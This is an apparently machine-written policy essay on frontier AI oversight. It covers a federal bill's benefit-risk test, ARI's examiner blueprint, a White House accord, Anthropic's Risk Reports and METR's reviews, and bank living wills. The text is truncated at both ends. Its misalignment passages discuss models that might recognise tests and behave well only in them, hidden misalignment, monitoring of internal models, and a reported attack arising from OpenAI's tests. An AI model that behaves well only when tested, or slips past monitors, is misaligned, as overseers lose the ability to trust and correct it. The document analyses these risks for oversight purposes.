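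The bill doesn't specify what to compare the model with. If a rival's model already provides $19 billion of the same benefits, the new one adds only $1 billion and fails the test at 1 in 1,000. An IVO that counted the full $20 billion would pass the model. The same problem affects the risk estimate, because a terrorist might be able to use the rival's model instead.

The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. The company's customers and shareholders would receive much of the $20 billion, while people who never used the model would share the danger. An IVO might also have to value benefits that don't exist yet. The developer of an internal research model could cite diseases the model may help cure, and an estimate of those benefits could justify almost any risk.

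The most serious flaw is that a developer can pass the test while leaving out a cheap safeguard. In the example, a better filter might cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of an epidemic to 1 in 10,000, which would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion. The definition doesn't require the filter because the model already passes without it. A rule that developers must add any safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost would require it. The bill's test also permits more risk as a model becomes more useful, with no upper limit.

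The Under Secretary could fix some of this, because the bill calls for regulations on minimum requirements for assessments. The regulations could set a common baseline, a method for estimating probabilities and a list of benefits that count. They probably couldn't impose a ceiling on risk that ignored the benefits, since that would conflict with the definition. Even so, requiring an outsider to answer the right question using a vague test seems better than requiring a precise audit of a framework that doesn't address that question.

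### When the safeguards fail the test

An IVO would recommend changes, but the bill doesn't plainly oblige the developer to make them. The developer only has to describe what it has done or intends to do. It could apparently reply that it disagrees and will do nothing, and the IVO would record that this was inadequate. The regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the Under Secretary might be able to use them to make some changes mandatory. A company that breaks the rules on assessment or reporting faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

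The bill's power to stop a model is in a separate section on emergencies. An IVO that found inadequate safeguards and an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could be conditional on safeguards, for instance by barring the model from biology work until a specified filter was running.

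A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

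The secretary's power to act against a model depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a chance today already poses a "present" risk, so the secretary could act against many models. But a court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require a sign that the harm was close. A model could then fail the benefit test by a wide margin and stay on sale because nobody could show that an attack was near.

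This section would also limit the government, since it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. ARI says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the bill would replace informal pressure with written findings and court review.

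### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. The bill's text is less clear, because a state could argue that obligations it enacted earlier are not "new", although the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws.

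In return, a state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries, and could sue for federal penalties. California's Attorney General currently has no clear right to see such summaries. Laws that apply to everyone would also stay in force, so California could probably still have brought its unfair competition and public nuisance case against OpenAI.

But states would lose the power to ask for more. New York's DIGIT could no longer use its rule-making power to add questions to the quarterly summaries. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers anything a frontier developer says. The bill penalises developers for false statements only in certain documents: transparency reports, registration statements and the responses that very large developers send the Under Secretary after an assessment. The quarterly summaries are not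 among them. (Other federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency.)

Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, but the bill does not delay preemption of state law. The state duties could therefore lapse as much as a year before the federal ones began. Legislators could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent took effect.

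The bill does not appear to have come to a vote. On 30 September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Government examiners first

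ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, starts from the view that no healthy market in IVOs exists, so government staff would do all the examining at first. The plan would cover any developer that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, regardless of revenue.

A federal regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

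- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The regulator would update the standards regularly, using developers' published commitments, government testing, independent research and the results of examinations. It could change the technical details but could not lower the margin of safety.

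Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework, which ARI calls "compliance assurance", and whether the framework meets the federal standards, which it calls "adequacy assurance". ARI would let private verifiers help with compliance assurance once they could do the work, but it would never delegate adequacy assurance because it considers that judgement a matter of public policy.

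Private verifiers would enter in three phases, one kind of risk at a time:

| Phase | Who examines each kind of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and one accredited verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | One verifier that the developer chooses and one that the government assigns |

In phase three, the verifier chosen by the government would serve as a check on the one chosen by the developer. If the developer's choice found nothing wrong and the government's choice found serious flaws, the regulator would investigate the difference. Developers would pay their fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The government would keep doing some examinations in every phase so that it could repeat a verifier's work. The text of the FRONTIER Act includes none of these safeguards,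 although its Under Secretary might add some by regulation.

ARI also rejects lasting immunity for verifiers. It accepts that limited protection could help the market start while government examiners do the same work, but it wants verifiers to be liable for negligence once the public relies mainly on private examinations. This seems a better balance than the bill's, because verifiers would have less protection as their mistakes became more dangerous.

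ARI wants the developer to halt further development or deployment during any dispute about whether a mitigation is adequate. That would give examiners far more power than an IVO has under the bill. But ARI doesn't specify who can raise such a dispute or how long it may last, so a weak objection could hold up a harmless model for months. Its emergency powers are more restrained, since an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

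Finding enough staff may be the hardest part of ARI's plan. ARI admits that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously as their number grew, which is why the plan leaves room for verifiers. The European AI Office is already short of staff, even though its rules don't require it to examine every developer's practices. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers, but the blueprint doesn't estimate how many examiners phase one would need.

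It also leaves the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. An examiner would have a clear standard to apply, but whoever wrote the standard would have to make the hard judgement. That is still better than leaving that judgement to the developer.

State laws would mostly survive, and states could go further than the federal rules. A developer could satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

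The blueprint is a proposal rather than a bill. ARI describes it as a statement of aspiration and says its support for any law will depend on the wording.

### Quarterly reports on automated research

ARI proposes a separate reporting system for the risk that capabilities will improve faster than a regulator can revise its standards if AI does more and more of the research that produces new models. Outsiders can't see this research because it happens inside companies, so ARI wants every covered developer to file a confidential report each quarter, and another within four business days of any material change. It borrowed the idea from the quarterly and urgent filings that public companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

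The metrics would cover four broad categories of research work, including safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI proposes the following:

- **Computing power:** the share that goes to autonomous work in each category.
- **Human review:** the rate at which people check the work, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines.
- **Meaningful oversight:** whether people can and do intervene before the company uses an output, whether the volume and speed leave time for a real check, whether supervisors have enough information and resources, and whether the review rules keep people in control of decisions.
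- **Researcher-equivalent hours:** the developer's own estimate of how much human labour the AI replaced, as a supplement only.
- **Material changes:** how far automation has increased, and which responses in the developer's framework the change has triggered.

An auditor could check the first two against computer logs, so they are harder to misrepresent than a general statement that people remain in charge. If agents produce 10,000 code changes a day and staff examine 200 of them, the review rate is 2%. If the agents produce 40,000 a day the next quarter and staff still examine 200, the rate falls to 0.5%, and an official can see that oversight has weakened even though nobody changed a policy.

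A company could still raise its review rate by having staff glance at more outputs, which is presumably why ARI adds the test of meaningful oversight. A company could also lower its reported share of autonomous work by counting a task as human whenever an employee pressed a button to start it. The regulator would have to define "autonomous" before it could compare companies.

These reports would fill a large gap in the state laws, because ARI would require the figures whether or not the company saw any danger in them. ARI would also protect companies from penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, which would reduce the temptation to measure less. A disclosure could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting.

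### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. The agreement covers internal controls on models, staff to monitor safety, outside audits and board oversight. It included no dates, but members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some, which appear in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

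| Commitment | First deadlines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls on models | A roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards will be |
| An internal team to monitor safety | Form it by 31 December | Whether the team can stop a release |
| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December | When the audit must finish, and who sees it |
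| Review by an independent board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording covers the Hugging Face attack fairly well, but biological risks much less.

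The companies will have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start work before the standards are settled. Without a standard, an auditor can describe what a company does but can't easily call it inadequate. Audit firms have a commercial interest in a broader and more detailed mandate, so any complaints they make about the accord should be discounted somewhat, but this problem is real regardless of who raises it.

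None of these deadlines requires a company to give its auditor's findings to the government. The companies have promised to announce their roadmaps, and progress reports on the controls go to the board committee. Officials could ask to see more, and companies would be free to refuse, though those that want good relations with the White House might agree.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept the commitments could be sued under ordinary consumer-protection law. California is already suing OpenAI partly over its assurances about safety. A company that openly withdrew would probably face only bad publicity and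 the president's anger.

The administration argues that companies know their own models best. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump pointed to "tremendous self-policing" and argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. That is a fair concern about government examiners, but it applies equally to the auditors the accord relies on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start and said it would not be the only step the companies took.

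Speed is a better argument for the accord. If the companies keep to the schedule, all six will have outside auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois's audits start in 2028 and the first duty to hire an IVO might not begin before 2029. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger. The two positions are compatible in the short term, since Congress could write the audits into law later, but legislators may treat the accord as a reason not to do so.

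The government reviews some frontier models under a separate, voluntary framework that resulted from an executive order of 2 June. The White House kept the framework confidential, and on 9 September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. There is much less reason to hide the standard officials use to judge a model than to hide the model's weaknesses, since secrecy about weaknesses can protect the public. Without the standard, developers can't know what safeguards the government expects, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

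## Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews of them

The public can read Anthropic's Risk Reports, apart from the redacted passages, but not the Model Reports that developers give the European AI Office or the quarterly summaries they send to California. Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports voluntarily in February 2026 and had published two by August. METR reviewed parts of both. Between August and October, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on one of the risks, which led to one of the reviews.

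### What the policy promises

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automating research. An internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy always meets this threshold.

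Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, unless it has already analysed the risks of a comparable one. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This commitment on internal models is stronger than California's law requires, though Anthropic decides what counts as "significant".

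A Risk Report must include:

- the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considered, and why it chose them
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the mitigations in place and how effective they are
- the risk that remains from each threat
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and why
- any noteworthy case in which the company's safeguards differed from its description of them in the previous report

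The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The FRONTIER Act's test also weighs benefits against risks, but an outside verifier would apply it.

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now commits only to its own planned safeguards, and recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The argument is coherent, but under this policy a Risk Report could describe high risk and still conclude that Anthropic should go ahead. If that decision relied heavily on the risks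 that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Trust would have to approve the report.

The policy requires outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

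Several groups receive different versions of the report.

| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| The public | Redacted; Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason |
| Staff with regular clearance | Minimally redacted |
| At least 200 employees | Unredacted |
| Outside reviewers in a full review | Unredacted, except where the law or the company's legal rights require otherwise; each reviewer may get only some sections |

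Under the policy, Anthropic doesn't send the full version to any public authority. California can fine a company under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but this policy may not be enforceable under that law because Anthropic says it handles the law's requirements in separate documents. OpenAI made a similar division between its two frameworks. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy, but the check will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

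### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), dated 14 August, describes the company's position as of 15 July. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's policy divides into known and novel weapons. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although California and the EU both require developers to assess the risk of them.

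*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blogger, compares the report's ratings with February's. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known weapons, though not above "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before. These ratings show whether a risk has risen or fallen but not by how much, and officials may have the same problem with the Model Report.

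**Misalignment.** This part of the report resembles a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that hidden, severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". It says its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were known or appeared only in certain situations, but that they are only "somewhat likely" to do so if it were hidden and present in all situations. For this worst case, the low rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

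Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, none of which it considers strong enough alone to justify "very unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Suppose each argument alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of what they were. If the four were independent, together they would cut the odds to 1/81. But if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the behavioural tests and the experience with earlier models could both provide no evidence, and the odds would then fall only to 1/9. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, so a reviewer would want to know how unlikely hidden misalignment would still be in that case.

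The safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company include software that checks records of the model's activity afterwards, isolated test environments, reviews of code changes, and filters that block some actions. Anthropic also describes how it monitors models during training and testing. A California official would have needed this kind of detail in June, because OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors, but a model's opinion is weak evidence about whether it is trustworthy.

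The report covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. SB 53 would not require a public report on it.

**Biological weapons.** From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious disclosure. The number of conversations doesn't establish how much danger there was, since most contractors presumably never asked about pathogens. But no one at Anthropic noticed the gap for eleven months.

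Anthropic published its February report during that period. An outsider who reviewed only the text could not have discovered that a safeguard was off for one group of users. Anthropic corrected the record in its August report because it must disclose differences between its safeguards and its earlier descriptions of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he doubted the value of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. He assumes, though, that the company isn't leaving out something worse.

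**Automated research.** Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's best tests of research ability had become too easy to show differences between strong models, so the company had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version of the report, it wrote that AI made this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

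### METR's reviews of the two reports

METR had already found problems with the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

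METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. A regulator who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the weakness of the report's evidence. The next model might be more dangerous, and a company could use similarly weak evidence to conclude wrongly that the risk was low.

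METR published two reviews of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR disclosed that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed no conclusions after the company's feedback, but readers have no other source for this.

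METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and drew on much more internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although the company had publicly said they had not.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more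 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But it understated the acceleration, because readers could not tell that the company was so close to its own threshold or might have passed it. Only someone with both versions could have discovered the understatement. California's "summary of any assessment" could mislead an official in the same way.

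### What the threshold means

The threshold is the point at which Anthropic considers AI research automated enough to call for much stronger safeguards. The company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it sees AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, or expects them to, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

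Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, training becomes effectively 3 × 3 = 9 times larger. At double the rate, it would become 9 × 9 = 81 times larger in a year.

The rate must be double both the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research and the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. On 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date, the company clarified that it would not count cases where AI's help merely offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then stay steady rather than accelerate out of control. The distinction is reasonable and Anthropic published the change, but a regulator should be wary of letting a company revise a threshold so soon before measuring itself against it.

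### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, so they depended partly on data Anthropic supplied.

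Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They compared how fast the company's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast the scores had risen since then.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
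| Result when METR included all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.4 result might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Work without clear right answers may have accelerated less.

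These figures do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. By this simple calculation, Anthropic's rate of progress is just short of double its past rate and well short of double the rate without AI. At the top of the confidence interval, 2.8, it would be more than double both. Because the threshold falls within the margin of error, a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether it has been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

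The assessment also shows why regulators need data on internal models. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change in the pace. A regulator that received reports only at release would have noticed the acceleration later.

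### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration of AI R&D, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

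According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to avoid speeding up its competitors' work by revealing confidential details. This is plausible, because details of how a company sped up its research would help its rivals do the same. But the same reason could be given for redacting almost any good evidence on this subject, so the public may never be able to check a company's claims about automated research. The public needs someone it trusts to read the evidence, and a government official bound by confidentiality could do that without helping a competitor.

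METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken the published figures for all the evidence behind its findings.

### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the assessment. The company gave its clearest answer five days later, on 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. In an earlier version of the filing, it had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It now said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

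*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) contrasts this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, because the system card describes a single model and the other statement describes the company's expected progress.

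The difference could affect whether the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, must get an outside review. The review rule applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that none has. But its list of planned safeguards at this threshold includes outside review of its Risk Reports. Reading the policy to require a review fits its purpose better, but Anthropic's own officer interprets the policy.

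The same list includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, which AI then checks for problems, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. Anthropic sets out its timetable for such work in a public roadmap, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. So crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do more, but not to pause while it puts the safeguards in place.

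The company may have made its plainest statement in a securities filing because investors can sue over misleading statements there. A Risk Report has no comparable audience with money at stake.

### Embedded assessors

METR has quickly gained more influence over its own text. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests itself. In October, Anthropic could still veto the misalignment review.

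On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's November assessment began two months before this announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, so it isn't a good guide to how narrow future redactions will be.

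OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
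| What the company can change | Narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Six people with broad access can investigate whatever problems they find, while a fixed scope might exclude the most important question. But four assessors can notice different problems, and OpenAI would find it harder to lose all of them without attracting attention. The public should learn more from either arrangement than from the auditors under the White House Accord, whose findings the companies don't have to publish.

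Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for income, but it does depend on them for access. It might soften a criticism to avoid losing that access, even if nobody asks it to. METR published its view that the August report was too reassuring, which is good evidence that this hasn't happened so far.

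### What a regulator could copy

A regulator could adopt, almost unchanged, the duty to correct earlier reports. It would ask each developer, at least every six months, where its safeguards had differed from its last description of them. To encourage honest answers, it could be more lenient about faults that a company finds and reports than about faults that an inspector finds. Such a rule should reveal faults like Anthropic's filter gap.

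It could also require reviewers to state whether withheld evidence affected their conclusions, which would help readers judge how far they can rely on the published part without revealing secrets. A regulator could also require access to the full report and compare its wording with the public version, as METR did with the "factor of 2".

Other parts depend on Anthropic's consent. The company decides which internal models count, who reviews the report, which sections they review and how much they can publish. METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover biological weapons, where Anthropic had found its most serious failure. Anthropic can also revise its thresholds or end the reports. The policy suggests that third parties should ultimately determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

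The European AI Office, which gets technical assistance from METR, could already demand much of this evidence for models on the market. California's Office of Emergency Services would need a new law even to see the private version of a Risk Report.

Any regulator would have trouble reviewing these reports quickly enough to influence decisions about a model. METR's last review of the August report came out nearly four months after the coverage date, and Mythos 5.2's system card followed four days later. To act in time, an official would have to start from the developer's draft instead of waiting for publication.

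Reviewing four risks at each of five developers twice a year would take about 24 full-time staff. This assumes that reviewing one risk at one developer takes two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of work, which adds up to roughly 1,100 weeks a year. The AI Office's safety team already has more than 24 people, though they have other duties and few could replace METR's specialists.

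## Bank resolution plans and drug-safety assessments: two older systems of mitigation reports

Mitigation reports on AI are so new that there is little evidence yet on whether they reduce risk. Two older American systems have a longer record. Makers of some risky drugs have had to assess their own safety measures since 2008, and large banks have filed plans for their own failure since 2012. (Regulators in nuclear power and aviation rely more on safety cases.)

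### How a living will works

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large American financial firms had made no specific preparations for bankruptcy. When one got into trouble, the government could let it collapse in disorder, as Lehman Brothers did, or support it with public money. Congress wanted a third option, so the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, that describe how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without severe damage to the economy.

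Two agencies review the plans: the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of failed banks. Their *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* explains that the law lets them reject a plan if they both find that it is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution". The agencies judge whether the plan is adequate, so a bank can't pass merely by following its own procedures.

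A plan covers the bank's strategy, the actions it would take, how its subsidiaries depend on one another, and whether its computer systems could produce the necessary data in a crisis. It has a public section and a confidential one. The regulators also publish their feedback letters, most recently to 15 banks in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Outsiders can therefore learn what the regulators thought of a plan, even though they can read only its public section.

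The regulators respond to weaknesses in steps.

| Step | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcoming | A weakness raises questions about whether the plan would work | The bank fixes it by the next full plan, or it may become a deficiency |
| Deficiency | Both agencies agree that a weakness could undermine the plan | The bank submits a revised plan by a deadline |
| Restrictions | The bank has not fixed a deficiency | The agencies can demand more capital or cash reserves, or limit the bank's growth and activities |
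| Forced sale | The deficiency remains two years after the restrictions began | The agencies can order the bank to sell assets or operations |

Each agency has teams that study one bank and teams that study one issue, such as access to cash, across all the banks. Oversight teams check that reviewers treat the banks consistently. The two agencies then reconcile their findings.

### The April 2016 decision

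The first plans, from July 2012, had significant gaps, and the agencies issued guidance on five common obstacles. In the next round, banks still made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. The FDIC found all 11 plans from the first group of banks not credible. The Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, so the banks faced no sanctions. In August 2014 the agencies warned the banks to show clear progress in their 2015 plans.

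On 13 April 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly rejected the resolution plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo (*Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The five banks had until 1 October to fix the deficiencies.

The regulators told each bank what to fix. JPMorgan, for example, had no adequate way to estimate how much cash its main subsidiaries would need during a bankruptcy. It had too few realistic options for selling parts of its business, and no fallback if its plan to shrink its trading operations failed. The regulators told it to build a better model of those cash needs, analyse the obstacles to each sale, name potential buyers and estimate what an orderly wind-down of its trading would cost.

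The regulators disagreed about two other banks. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Because the regulators did not jointly reject either plan, both banks only had to fix shortcomings by July 2017. Requiring both regulators to agree protects a bank from one agency's mistake, but it also lets a plan that one regulator considers unworkable stand for another year.

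By December, four of the five banks had fixed their deficiencies. Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three. The other two concerned its corporate structure and the services its subsidiaries share. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), the regulators barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank company. They also threatened to cap some of its assets if its next attempt failed. Wells Fargo submitted an adequate plan in March 2017, and the regulators lifted the restrictions in April (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017).

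The restrictions were severe enough to make the bank act, but they did not interrupt service to existing customers. This is only one case, but it is the clearest evidence from either system that a graded sanction can get a company to fix a weakness.

Banks had also made practical changes before the 2016 decision. The eight largest had all joined an agreement under which trading partners temporarily give up the right to cancel certain contracts when a bank fails. Many banks had rewritten contracts with suppliers so that essential services would continue during a bankruptcy. A company can improve a report without changing anything else, but these changes would affect what happens in a crisis.

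### Later rounds

regreport.info's *Four big banks’ ‘living wills’ (out of eight) still need work* (2017) and *Fed, FDIC announce 2019 ‘living will’ results* (2019) report the results of two later rounds. The agencies announced the more recent ones in *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) and *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

| Plans filed | Feedback | Result for the largest banks |
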